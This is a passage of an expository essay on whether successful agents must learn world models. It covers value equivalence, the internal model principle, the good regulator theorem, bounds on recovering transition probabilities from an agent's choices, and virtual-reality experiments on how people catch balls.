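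Each policy and function adds equations that a model must satisfy, so adding more of either can only rule models out. Grimm and colleagues give an upper limit on how many of a model's numbers these equations leave free. In the city with 20 junctions and five turns, suppose the agent considers one policy per turn, which always takes that turn. With k linearly independent functions, the limit is 20 × (100 − 5k). Each function lowers it by 100, and with 20 functions only the true transition function is left. One of the 20 can be a constant, whose equations every model satisfies, so 19 informative functions are enough. If the agent considers only one of these policies, the limit never falls below 1,600, because no equation involves the turns that the policy doesn't take.

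Their experiments suggest why an engineer might prefer a model that is accurate only about value. They limited how complex a model could be, trained some models to predict the next state and others to be value equivalent, and had an agent plan with each. The tasks included moving through four connected rooms and catching a falling object. In both, the value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when the limit on complexity was tight. A small model trained to predict states uses part of its limited capacity on details that never affect a decision.

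The weather can be such a detail. Suppose each state of the city records both the junction and whether it is raining, but rain affects neither the roads nor the courier's pay. The city now has 40 states, and its transition function has 7,800 free numbers, although 1,900 are enough to describe how the van moves. A model that has to be right for every conceivable function v must also forecast the rain, because v could give wet and dry junctions different values, although no value function in this city does.

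Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore require a model to be right only about each policy's value function under the given reward. A model that forecasts rain every day then meets the requirement. They prove that if a model gives the right values for all deterministic policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the real environment. An engineer who leaves out even one of these policies loses that guarantee, because the omitted policy might be the only optimal one. Unlike the earlier condition, this one is usually met by many different models, however many policies the engineer includes. But if the company starts to pay a bonus for parcels that arrive dry, the value functions will depend on the weather, and the model that always forecasts rain will get them wrong.

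Grimm and colleagues connect this idea to MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind that plans with a learned model. They show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training reduces an upper limit on the model's errors about value. Successful planning by such a system is therefore weak evidence that its model can predict what the environment will look like next.

Value equivalence shows which models would serve an agent that plans, but not that an agent must have a model. It is also stricter than good behaviour requires. A courier who misjudged the value of every junction could still choose the best turns if she ranked the junctions in the right order.

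### The disturbance a controller cancels

In the 1970s, control engineers reached a related conclusion about what a controller must contain. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, states informally that a good controller contains a model of whatever generates the signals it has to track.

A cruise control is set to hold a car at 100 km/h. The road begins to climb at a steady slope, and the engine needs 10 extra units of throttle. If the controller adds 2 units for each km/h of missing speed, the car settles at 95 km/h, because the controller supplies 10 units only while the car is 5 km/h too slow. A controller ten times as sensitive cuts the shortfall to half a km/h but can't remove it. Engineers remove the shortfall with an integrator, which keeps a running total of past errors and sets the throttle according to that total. Once the car settles at 100 km/h, the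 total stops changing and the integrator keeps supplying the 10 extra units.

The integrator is a model of a constant disturbance, since its state stays constant until an error changes it. It can cancel a slope of any steepness, but it contains no information about engines or where the road goes. On a road that rose and fell in regular waves, it would always lag behind, so the controller would need a component that oscillates with the same period as the waves.

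Wonham proves a general version for systems with finitely many states. He assumes that the whole system settles into perfect regulation and that the controller receives an outside signal only when there is an error. While regulation is perfect, the controller's next state can therefore depend only on its present one, so if the disturbance keeps changing, the controller has to go through matching changes by itself. Wonham also assumes that the controller's behaviour over time is enough to distinguish the states of the disturbance's source. Together, these assumptions imply that the controller's dynamics include a faithful copy of that source.

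Unlike the model recovery theorem, this theorem shows where the information is. But the copy covers only a process that runs independently of the controller, so it is not a model of how the environment responds to actions. A controller that must cancel one class of disturbance needs a copy only of what produces that class.

### Storing enough for a game not yet named

The good regulator theorem makes a broader claim with weaker support, although Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, limited it to regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, point out that artificial-life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. These systems suggest that the theorem does not extend easily beyond its original setting.

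John Wentworth examined the proof in a 2021 essay, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*. Conant and Ashby assume that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly and tries to make the outcome as predictable as possible. If two responses to the same state led to different outcomes, always using the one whose outcome is more common overall would make outcomes more predictable than mixing the two. An optimal regulator therefore never mixes such responses, and one without needless randomness gives a single fixed response to each state, which is all that "model" means in the theorem.

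Wentworth repairs the theorem by giving the regulator information in two rounds. After the first round, the regulator must decide what to remember. The second round includes information about which "game" it is playing, meaning which choices will lead to good results, and the regulator acts only after receiving it.

Suppose the courier who chooses between island and town parcels hears the harbour report at breakfast, then learns the day's rates from the dispatcher, and loads her van at noon. Island parcels still earn £10, but only if the drawbridge is down. If town parcels always earn £4, she needs to remember only whether the chance of the bridge being down, given the report, is above or below 40 per cent, which takes one bit. If the town rate could be any whole number of pounds from £1 to £9, she has to remember which of ten bands the probability falls in, which takes up to 3.3 bits. If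 it could be any amount between nothing and £10, she has to remember the probability itself.

Wentworth's general argument is similar. If two reports justify the same beliefs about the system, the same decisions are best in every game, so a regulator that stores as little as possible does not distinguish between them. If the reports justify different beliefs, and those beliefs lead to different best decisions in some possible game, the regulator has to distinguish between them. When this is true of every pair of different beliefs, what the regulator stores must correspond exactly to the probabilities that the report justifies, however it encodes them.

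This result requires that storage be scarce and that the regulator be optimal. A courier with a tape recorder could keep the whole broadcast without working out anything until noon. The stored probabilities are also about the unknown facts that matter to the decision, in this case the bridge's position at noon, and those facts need not include how the environment responds to actions. Still, the result explains why an agent must retain more when it could face a wider range of objectives, even if it will face only one of them.

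### Competence that sometimes fails

All these results except the experimental ones assume perfect performance. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) consider agents that perform suboptimally, sometimes fail badly, and have actions that work only in some states.

The main example is a robot arm at a table with coloured blocks. Its actions are whole manoeuvres, such as picking up the orange block. Each action has an intent, a probability distribution over what should happen when the robot performs it. An action is "afforded" in a state if what actually happens there is close to the intent. Picking up a block is afforded when the hand is next to it, but not when the hand is across the room and closes on empty air.

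The agent faces tasks drawn at random from a distribution that includes all the sequential goals up to some depth. Its chance of success on a task must be within ζ of the best possible chance. ζ is an absolute difference, unlike the proportional failure rate δ, so if the best possible chance is 0.9 and ζ is 0.1, the agent needs at least 0.8. It may miss this standard on some tasks, with a probability of at most η (which Khetarpal and colleagues write as δ). The proof assumes that the goals vary between tasks but the transition function does not.

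As in the model recovery theorem, an observer estimates a transition probability P by offering the agent a choice between "at most k" and "more than k" successes in N trials. For every afforded pair of a state and an action, the theorem states that

Pr( |P̂ − P| ≥ φ + ε ) ≤ ρ^(Nε) / (1 − ρ),

where φ = ½ √( (1 + ζ) / (N(1 − ζ)) ) and ρ = 2√( η(1 − η) ).

The left side is the probability that the estimate P̂ is wrong by at least φ + ε, where ε is any positive margin the observer chooses. φ comes from the permitted shortfall and the limited number of trials, and it would remain even if the agent always met its standard. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The right side allows for the tasks on which the agent misses its standard. The theorem's statement defines N as the depth of the tasks, but the proof uses it for the number of trials, so the agent has to be competent at goals of depth 2N +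 1. The proof also requires ζ and η to be below one half.

If an agent occasionally fails, an observer has to read its answers differently. In the earlier example with P = 0.3 and ten trials, a good agent switches to "at most k" at k = 3. If the agent wrongly answers "at most" at k = 0, an observer looking for the first such answer would estimate the probability as zero. Khetarpal and colleagues instead choose the single switching point that disagrees with the fewest answers. A switch at 3 disagrees with one answer and a switch at 0 disagrees with two, so the estimate is still 0.3.

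With 100 trials, ζ = 0.1 and η = 0.05, φ is about 0.055, and the formula gives a chance of at most 3 per cent that the error exceeds 0.105. The proof derives this limit separately for estimates that are too high and too low, so a cautious reader would double it to 6 per cent. If the agent misses its standard on a fifth of tasks, 100 trials guarantee nothing at that margin, because the formula's limit is greater than 1. With 1,000 trials, the chance of an error above about 0.07 is less than 1 in 5,000, even after doubling, but the agent would have to meet the same standard on goals of depth 2,001.

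These figures assume that failures on different tasks are independent, which may well be untrue of real agents. Suppose a courier believes the bridge is down half the time when the true figure is 30 per cent. Her wrong answers will all fall between those two figures, and together they will move the switching point. Her overall failure rate can still be small if the observer asks about many other transitions that she judges correctly. A low average failure rate therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate for any particular transition unless the failures are scattered.

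Khetarpal and colleagues also tested whether partial models help with planning. A language model predicted the results of moves in a simulated block-arranging task, and a search procedure looked for a sequence that earned a reward. With three blocks, a search over all moves found no reward within its limit of four simulations. A search restricted to moves that the language model classified as afforded found one after 2.75 simulations on average, over four runs. This small test examined whether ignoring most actions makes a search more efficient. It did not recover a model from the agent's behaviour, so it provides no evidence for the theorem's bound.

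The theorem covers only afforded actions, which limits what an observer can conclude from it. By definition, the results of these actions stay close to what the agent intends, so the theorem guarantees accuracy only where surprises are least likely. A robot could meet the theorem's conditions by handling every block within reach almost perfectly, and still be unable to predict what happens when it tries to grasp one from across the room.

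## Where the model recovery theorem stops applying

The model recovery theorem assumes an agent whose failure rate stays below 1 on deep goals, in an environment that is finite, connected, unchanging and fully visible. Weakening one of these conditions sometimes only loosens the guarantee, and sometimes removes it for some or all transitions.

### Shallow goals and high failure rates

Depth and failure rate appear in the bound, so their effect is easy to calculate. The table gives the bound for P = 0.5, where it is widest.

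| Goal depth n | Trials N | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.58 |
| 11 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The entries of 0.50 and above guarantee nothing, because any estimate between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of a true value of 0.5. These include the entries for a perfect agent at depth 3 and for an agent with a failure rate of 0.9 at depth 11. At depth 101, the agent with the 0.9 failure rate gives the same bound as a perfect agent at depth 11.

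The theorem's statement covers any depth above 1, but its proof uses only goals of depth 3, 5, 7 and so on. At depth 2 the formula gives a number that the proof doesn't support, and an even depth adds nothing to the odd depth below it.

For a perfect agent, the bound is too loose at large depths. Such an agent's switching point k* differs from N × P by at most 1, so the estimate k*/N is wrong by at most 1/N. At depth 101 that is 0.02, whereas the bound gives 0.07. Richens and colleagues show that for small δ and large n, one part of the error shrinks like 1/n, and another, due entirely to the agent's imperfection, shrinks more slowly, like δ/√n.

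### Rare events

If the drawbridge jams on one crossing in a hundred (P = 0.01), the error bound for a perfect agent at a depth of 101 is 0.014. That is larger than the probability itself, so an estimate of zero would satisfy the bound.

The observer gets an estimate of zero. The chance of no jam in 50 crossings is about 0.61, so a perfect courier commits to "at most 0 jams", just as she would if the bridge could never jam. "More than 0" becomes the better commitment only at 69 crossings or more, which requires a depth of at least 139. A courier with a failure rate of 0.5 can still choose "at most 0" at up to 109 crossings, and one with a failure rate of 0.9 at up to 238.

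A useful estimate requires far greater depth. To guarantee that an estimate of a 1 per cent probability is within a tenth of its true value, the depth must be about 19,800 under the formula, or about 2,000 under the sharper limit for perfect agents.

Richens and colleagues say that agents that are imperfect or limited in depth need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions. The bound is zero when a transition's probability P is 0, because an agent with any failure rate below 1 never commits to something impossible. The observer will therefore always estimate an impossible transition's probability as zero, but can't conclude from an estimate of zero that the transition is impossible.

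### A room the agent is never sent to

The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth n, but its proof uses only about N goals for each transition, one for each useful value of the threshold k. The city with 20 junctions and five turns has 2,000 combinations of junction, turn and destination, so with N = 50 trials the proof uses about 100,000 goals. That is a tiny fraction of all goals of that depth, because, as Cifuentes points out, the total grows doubly exponentially with n. A binary search over k would need only about six goals per transition, as long as the agent's answers were consistent.

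Each transition still needs goals of its own. Suppose a robot works in one of two buildings, A or B, each with a lobby, a ward, a laboratory and a storeroom. The storeroom's only door opens onto the lobby and sticks. When the robot pushes the door from inside, it gets out 90 per cent of the time in building A and 10 per cent of the time in building B. Otherwise it stays where it is and can push again. The buildings are otherwise identical, and both are connected, since the robot can always get into the storeroom and will eventually get out.

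Now suppose the robot's owners set it goals of any depth, but with every target in the other three rooms. A trip into the storeroom begins and ends in the lobby and achieves no sub-goal, so it can't improve the robot's chances. The best possible chance of success on each goal is therefore the same in both buildings. A robot that never opens the storeroom door also has the same chance of success in both, so if its policy is perfect in building A, the same policy is perfect in building B.

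An observer who knows every choice this robot would make on its own goals can't tell which building it is in, because the chance that one push gets it out could be any number above zero. Greater depth doesn't help, and the failure rate is already zero. The observer could still recover the probabilities for moves among the other three rooms to any accuracy.

Sending the robot into the storeroom wouldn't necessarily help either. Suppose the only route from the ward to the laboratory ran through it. The robot would push the sticking door on every trip, but in both buildings it would be certain to achieve the goal of eventually reaching the laboratory. To tell the buildings apart, an observer needs goals that depend on the results of individual pushes, such as getting out at the first attempt more than k times in N.

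The robot loses nothing through its ignorance until someone changes its goals. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) calculates such a loss for a related case, learning from demonstrations. In its example, the demonstrator always takes the same action, which gives a reward of 1/2. A second action, which the demonstrator never tries, gives a reward of 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. The demonstrations are identical, so a learner must choose the second action with the same probability p in both environments. It loses (1 − p)/2 on average in the first and p/2 in the second, so it loses at least 1/4 in one of them. A learner that copies the demonstrator exactly loses 1/2 in the first environment. Trying the second action once would have shown the learner which environment it was in.

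### Complete failure on some goals

If an agent fails completely at even one of the goals that the theorem covers, its failure rate in the theorem is 1, and the bound no longer limits the error in the recovered model. Real agents may well fail completely at some goals while succeeding at most others, so Richens and colleagues tested whether a model can still be recovered from such agents.

They generated a random environment with 20 states and five actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state. They trained ten agents at each of 11 sample sizes, ranging from 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement. They then recovered the transition probabilities from each agent's policy, using goals of different maximum depths. The table gives some of the average errors.

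| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Average error fell from 0.171 to 0.031, although the agents failed completely on some goals at every sample size and depth. Richens and colleagues also measured the greatest depth each agent could reach with an average failure rate of 0.04. The error fell with this depth at about the rate the theorem predicts for agents that meet its conditions.

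For the agents with the least experience, 500 steps, increasing the goal depth from 10 to 600 reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155. These agents had seen each of the 100 combinations of state and action about five times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from five trials gives an average error of about 0.13. With 100 trials per combination, the average after 10,000 steps, the error would be about 0.03. The errors at depth 600 are close to these, so the models recovered from deep goals seem to roughly match what the agents had learned, including their mistakes.

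Every agent in the experiment was model-based, meaning that it estimated the transition function from its experience and planned with that estimate. The recovery algorithm used only the resulting policy, so the experiment fairly tests whether an observer can recover a model from behaviour. It provides no evidence that model-free training produces a model, because Richens and colleagues had built one into each agent.

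### Goals that are simple but nearly impossible

For the experiment, Richens and colleagues used the two-alternative goals that Cifuentes later studied, which offer a run of successes or a run of failures, rather than the "at most k" goals from the main proof. This difference helps explain how an agent can fail completely at some goals and still have a fairly accurate model.

A small error in one probability can compound over many trials into an almost total failure. Suppose the van reaches the island with probability 0.3, but the courier believes it is 0.25. The dispatcher offers her a choice between eleven arrivals in a row and fifty failed attempts in a row. By her figures the fifty failed attempts are more likely, so she chooses them. Their actual probability is about 1 per cent of the probability of eleven arrivals, so her failure rate on this goal is 0.99.

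The same compounding makes the agent's choices informative. Each further arrival in the run multiplies its probability by 0.3. A courier with δ = 0.4 may settle for 60 per cent of the best chance, but being wrong by a whole arrival could leave her with less than that. Cifuentes proves that the error of an estimate from such goals shrinks like (log n)/n. This holds for perfect agents and, at roughly three times the depth, for agents with a failure rate below 1/2, as long as they don't randomize. For an imperfect agent, this is faster than the 1/√n in the original theorem. The number of goals needed for each transition grows only in proportion to n.

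An observer has to know that the agent is competent at these goals, but even the best possible courier would achieve fifty failures in a row only once in about 55 million attempts. So nobody could establish her failure rate by watching her try. Richens and colleagues could calculate failure rates because they had generated the environment themselves. With the original either-or goals, the better commitment succeeds at least half the time, so an observer could check the agent's record.

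### Average competence

Nayebi proves a recovery theorem that needs only a low average failure rate, δ̄, over all transitions and all thresholds k. Instead of looking for a single switch, the observer adds up how often the agent commits to "more than k" across all the thresholds. The proof contains a constant that one can choose freely. With one convenient choice, the average error of the recovered probabilities is at most

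√3/√N + 1.5 δ̄,

plus a term that shrinks like 1/N. With 1,000 trials and an average failure rate of 0.05, the first two terms come to 0.13.

As N grows, the first term goes to zero but the second does not. No amount of depth can therefore make up for an average failure rate of 0.05, whereas in the original theorem enough depth makes up for any failure rate below 1.

A better proof would not remove this limit. Suppose the true probability is 0.3 and the courier believes it is 0.35. In 1,000 trials she switches at about 350 instead of 300, so she answers wrongly at about 50 of the thresholds. She fails almost completely at most of those 50 and never fails at the other thresholds, so her average failure rate is just under 0.05. The observer's estimate is 0.35. With a million trials she would switch at about 350,000, and the estimate would still be 0.35.

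A courier whose failure rate was at most 0.9 on every goal could not make this mistake. At 340, "more than k" has well under a hundredth of the chance of "at most k", so she would have to choose "at most k". An agent with a high failure rate on every goal can therefore reveal a probability more precisely than one that rarely fails but fails completely when it does.

Nayebi's guarantee is also an average over transitions, so it doesn't cover any particular transition. The agent's performance must be averaged over the goals used in the proof, so a high success rate on ordinary deliveries doesn't show that the guarantee applies.

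### Trials that cannot be repeated

The proof requires that the agent can return to the same state and try the same action again. If there is no way back from the island, a goal that requires N left turns at the market allows at most one arrival at the island, on the last turn. At k = 0, the chance of "at most k" is (1 − P)^N and the chance of "more than k" is P(1 − P)^(N−1). Which is larger depends only on whether P is below or above one half. At higher values of k, "more than k" is impossible.

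If P is 0.3, a perfect courier always commits to "at most k", and the estimate is zero, an error of 0.3. With 50 trials, the formula would put the error below 0.065, so the theorem is false, not just unproved, without the assumption that the environment is connected.

The two-alternative goals recover part of what is lost. The dispatcher can ask the courier to choose between one arrival and a run of failures, because a failed attempt leaves her on the quay, where she can try again. If P is 0.3, her choices place it between about 0.28 and 0.32, as before. But if P is above one half, her choices show only that it is above one half, because a closer estimate would require two arrivals in a row, which are impossible.

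Recovery also goes wrong if the probabilities change over time. Suppose the bridge is down half the time in summer and a tenth of the time in winter. The goals have no deadline, so a courier who commits to "more than k" can wait for summer, and one who commits to "at most k" can wait for winter. With ten trials, the better commitment changes at k = 3, so the observer estimates a probability of 0.3, which is wrong in both seasons.

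An observer can fix this by including the season in the state, which gives each season its own transition probabilities. This works because seasons recur. If engineers rebuild the bridge, the van can never return to a state with the old bridge. Including the van's mileage in the state causes the same problem, because mileage never repeats. An observer may leave it out only if it has no effect on what happens next. In an infinite environment, states may also fail to recur because a van could wander further and further away and never return to the market.

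A deadline causes a different problem. Suppose the drive back to the market takes an hour from the island and five minutes from the quay. A courier with limited time might commit to few arrivals at the island so that she has time to finish, even if she knows the bridge is usually down. Her choices would then depend on travel times as well as on P.

### Agents that randomize

The original theorem covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation. Cifuentes extends it to agents that choose at random, if δ is below 1/2.

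The condition is necessary for this kind of goal. The probabilities of "at most k" and "more than k" add up to 1, so a courier who chooses between them by tossing a coin and then drives perfectly succeeds half the time. The best possible chance of success is at most 1, so her failure rate is at most 1/2. She can do this at every threshold without knowing anything about the bridge.

Below 1/2, the agent has to favour the better commitment whenever it is clearly better. With δ = 0.2, for example, it must do so once the better commitment has a chance above 0.625. The observer records which commitment the agent is more likely to make at each threshold and looks for the last k at which it doesn't favour "at most k". This requires the agent's probabilities of choosing each action, or enough repeated questions to estimate them. The error is at most

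√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln( 2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ) ).

L grows without limit as δ approaches 1/2. For P = 0.5 and 50 trials, the bounds compare as follows.

| Failure rate δ | Agent that never randomizes | Agent that may randomize |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | none |

### Agents that cannot see everything

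Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must learn if it sees only part of the state. Cifuentes proves that the bound for randomizing agents still holds, even for an agent that sees nothing.

This is because the goals demand so little skill. A blindfolded courier can commit to "at most k" or "more than k" with her first turn and then turn at random forever. Eventually the van will have turned left at the market N times. She can complete the trials without seeing, and might even achieve the goal without finding out that she had, but she still has to know which commitment is better.

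This result depends on stating the goals in terms of where the van really is. If the goals mentioned only what the courier sees, and every place looked the same to her, she could achieve them perfectly without knowing anything about the city. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions an observer could recover in less extreme cases. He also warns that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false, since random driving would no longer be the best way to finish.

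Another approach is to recover what the agent will observe instead of the hidden states. To repeat a trial, an observer then has to restore everything the agent could have learned from its history, which may be impossible. For example, the courier's sealed envelope holds the same note however often she opens it. But if each shift started with a fresh envelope, the dispatcher could ask the courier to bet on whether more than k of the next N notes would say "hospital". Her answers would distinguish a probability of 0.6 from one of 0.9.

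Goyal and Yadav use fresh starts of this kind in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is an environment whose state the agent can't fully see.) They show that if the environment resets between episodes, an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a predictive model of its observations. It is enough to reach a situation in which the agent should hold nearly the same beliefs about the hidden state, rather than reproduce a history exactly. This adds a small, bounded error but requires exponentially fewer samples. Their result assumes optimal agents, which is more competence than the original theorem requires, and it doesn't apply to an agent that has a single unbroken history.

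Nayebi shows that partial observation also forces an agent to remember things. Suppose the dispatcher gives the courier one of two radio messages before she reaches the market. The envelope says "hospital" with probability 0.8 after the first message and 0.2 after the second. The market looks the same to her in either case, so if she has forgotten the message, she must bet the same way after both. Whichever bet she makes will be the better one after one message. After the other, she will win 20 per cent of the time when she could have won 80 per cent, a shortfall of three quarters. Her average shortfall over the two cases is therefore 0.375, and choosing her bet by tossing a coin doesn't reduce it. If her average shortfall is lower than that, she must have kept some trace of the message.

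### Questions about what would have happened

Even with an exact transition function, you can't answer every question about an environment. Nayebi's proof, translated to the city, involves two sets of wardens. In one city, the wardens toss a coin each time the van is at the market, and the result decides whether the van reaches the island, whichever way the courier turns. In the other, the coin decides which turn leads to the island. In both cities, each turn leads to the island half the time.

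Suppose the courier turns left and reaches the island. Turning right would also have got her there in the first city, but not in the second. Every policy has the same chance of achieving any given goal in both cities, so no goal, whatever its depth, can be used to tell which city she is in.

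## Experiments on human movement: skill without a model, and models that hold only locally

The theorems establish what success requires, but not how a successful agent works. Psychologists can investigate this directly in people by changing one feature of a task without warning and seeing whether the person's movements change with it.

### Catching a fly ball

In 1968, Chapman showed that a baseball outfielder could run to catch a high ball by watching how its image rises. The outfielder would not need to know the ball's distance, speed or direction, or how strongly gravity pulls it down. Predicting where the ball will land from the early part of its flight would require all of these.

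Suppose the ball is coming straight towards her. The tangent of her angle of gaze is the ball's height above her eyes divided by its horizontal distance from her. The table gives this tangent for a fielder who stands still while a ball travels towards her at 20 metres per second and stays in the air for four seconds. The calculation leaves out air resistance and rounds gravity to 10 m/s².

| Seconds after the hit | Ball will land where she stands | Ball will land 10 m in front | Ball will land 10 m behind |
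|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

If she is in the right place, the tangent grows by 0.25 every second. If the ball will land in front of her, the growth slows, and if it will land behind her, the growth speeds up. So she can try to keep the image rising steadily by running forward when it slows and back when it speeds up. Researchers call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) compare the steadily rising image to a lift going up at constant speed.

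A short calculation shows why this works. If she keeps the tangent growing at a constant rate c, it equals ct after t seconds. The ball's height is ½gt(T − t), where g is gravity and T is the length of the flight. Dividing height by tangent gives the horizontal distance between her and the ball, g(T − t)/2c, which reaches zero when the ball comes down. She doesn't need to know g or T, and she never works out where the ball will land.

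The exact formula fails when there is air resistance, but McLeod, Reed and Dienes explain in *The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching* that a looser rule is enough: the fielder only has to keep her angle of gaze rising without letting it reach 90 degrees. If the ball were going to land in front of her, the angle would fall back to zero, and if it were going to pass overhead, the angle would exceed 90 degrees.

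The rule isn't enough for a fielder who starts well to one side of the ball's path, because people can't run fast enough to make up the sideways distance late in the flight. McLeod and colleagues therefore add a second rule, based on how fast she has to turn to keep the ball in view. Neither rule explains the final movement of the hands, which begins a few hundred milliseconds before the catch. The original rule also doesn't explain how a fielder judges whether she can reach the ball at all, and *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) concludes that people judge this in some other way.

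McLeod and colleagues filmed five amateur cricketers taking 40 catches each. A machine threw every ball along the same path, and the fielders started from four positions in rotation. They were still running just before the catch, even though they could have learned where the ball came down, run there and waited. In the last fifth of a second before the catch, their average speed was 1.45 metres per second in their first 12 catches and 1.62 in their last 12, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

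### Changing the ball's path in flight

Filming ordinary catches can't show whether fielders predict where the ball will land. A fielder who knew the landing point in advance and ran there at a constant speed, arriving just in time, would also see the ball's image rise steadily. To tell the two explanations apart, experimenters have to make the ball move in a way that real balls don't.

Fink, Foo and Warren (2009), in *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, did this with eight baseball players and four softball players from university teams. The players wore head-mounted displays and ran freely in a space 40 feet square, and some of the virtual balls followed physically impossible paths (Brown University, 2010). The players kept adjusting their running to cancel the acceleration of the ball's image. This fitted Chapman's strategy better than either a mental calculation of the trajectory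 or a rival rule of running so that the image traces a straight line.

A smaller experiment shows the cause and effect more clearly. McLeod, Reed and colleagues, in *How soccer players head the ball*, had two amateur footballers head 480 virtual balls each. On half the trials the ball left its natural path in mid-flight and continued in a straight line at constant speed, reaching the same place at the same time as it otherwise would have, so a player who carried on as before would have met it. But the change stopped the angle of gaze from rising, and 300 to 400 milliseconds later both players accelerated forward. They ended up 14.5 centimetres further forward on average. One player's success rate fell from 75 to 66 per cent, and the other's from 74 to 57 per cent.

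This rules out a player who judges the landing point once and then runs to it, but not one who keeps updating the prediction from the ball's latest movement. Such a player would expect gravity to bend the straight path downwards, conclude that the ball was going to fall short, and run forward too. McLeod and colleagues concede that other strategies that assume a natural flight might produce the same response.

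They also found that the players brought the image back towards its normal speed for that stage of the flight, as if they remembered the usual pattern. Under the internal model principle, such a memory would be a model of the signal a controller has to track, which is much less than a model of how balls move.

Warren concluded more broadly that the fly-ball results count against theories in which people carry a model of the world and its physical laws in their heads. On the strongest version of this view, current visual information is both necessary and sufficient for skilled movement, so no stored model is needed. When people lose sight of the ball, they fall back on cruder strategies and do worse.

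The experiments support part of this. They identify a cue that guides running, since fielders ran differently when the cue changed. But a fielder could also have an accurate model of the ball's flight and use it for something else, such as deciding whether the ball is worth chasing, so experiments on running alone can't show that the brain contains no such model.

### A predictive account of the same catches

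A more recent experiment disputes even the narrower claim about running. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, propose that fielders do estimate the landing point, and that they update the estimate as they run. At launch, the ball's real diameter s divided by the angle θ that it takes up in the fielder's view gives its distance. Multiplying that distance by ω, the rate at which her gaze rises, gives the ball's upward speed. A ball stays up for twice its upward speed divided by gravity, so the flight time is

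T = 2sω / (gθ).

The flight time, together with the ball's speed towards her and to the side, gives the landing point. Unlike Chapman's strategy, this calculation depends on gravity. If gravity is 10 per cent stronger than she assumes, she will overestimate the flight time by 10 per cent.

Aguado and López-Moliner tested this in virtual reality and analysed data from 11 people, who each ran to intercept up to 900 footballs. Gravity was either normal or 10 per cent stronger or weaker. Under stronger gravity, people's paths bent further away from the ball. A simulated fielder that followed the cancellation strategy couldn't reproduce this pattern, even with extra adjustable settings. A predictive fielder could, if it used a blend of about 19 per cent Earth's gravity and 81 per cent the simulated gravity.

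The display hid the ball for the last tenth of each flight, and participants pressed a button when they thought it had come down. Their timing errors matched an estimate that gave Earth's gravity about half the weight, so they seem to have relied more on their prior assumptions once the ball was hidden.

This does not clearly overturn the earlier result. Aguado and López-Moliner point out that without a change in gravity, the two accounts predict almost the same paths. But all their balls flew along parabolas, so they did not repeat the test with impossible paths. They also allow that people might pick up the simulated gravity from the moving image, without any stored representation of it.

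The choice between a rule and a model may also not be a sharp one. Aguado and López-Moliner mention work by Belousov and colleagues on a simulated fielder designed to choose the best movements given noisy observations. The fielder sometimes behaves as the simple rules describe and sometimes predicts, depending on how long the ball is in the air and how well the fielder can see it. Running as Chapman's strategy prescribes is therefore not enough to show that a person isn't using a model.

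### Looking where the ball will be

Eye movements are better evidence of prediction, because the eyes can get to a place before the ball does. Diaz, Cooper and colleagues (2013), in *Saccades to future ball location reveal memory-based prediction*, had participants hit a virtual ball with a racquet after it bounced. Before the bounce, the participants' eyes jumped to where the ball would be afterwards. When Diaz and colleagues changed how elastic the ball was, participants adjusted these predictions accurately. Nothing visible before a bounce shows how elastic a ball is, so participants must have drawn on earlier bounces.

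The predictions may be less precise than this suggests. In *Predictive eye movements when hitting a bouncing ball*, Mann, Nakamoto and colleagues tracked 23 novices hitting virtual tennis balls and found such jumps on only about two thirds of trials. The novices looked at a point above the bounce, not at where the ball would be shortly after bouncing.

It is also unclear how much these glances help. In *The role of prediction and visual tracking strategies during manual interception* (Arthur, Vine and colleagues, 2024), 41 people intercepted virtual tennis balls that could come from either of two places. Those who looked in advance at the correct place were no better at intercepting the ball. They were predicting where a ball would start, though, and predicting a bounce might be more useful. Diaz's participants had learned something about how the ball behaved, whether or not they used it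 to guide their hands.

### Catching in orbit

If people do use a model, an experimenter can try to identify its assumptions by testing people where those assumptions are false. McIntyre, Zago and Berthoz (2001), in *Does the brain model Newton's laws?*, studied astronauts on the space shuttle's Neurolab mission. *Gravity as a Strong Prior* describes the task, which began on the third day of the flight. A ball moved down towards the astronaut's hand at a constant 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7 metres per second. On Earth, it would have sped up as it fell.

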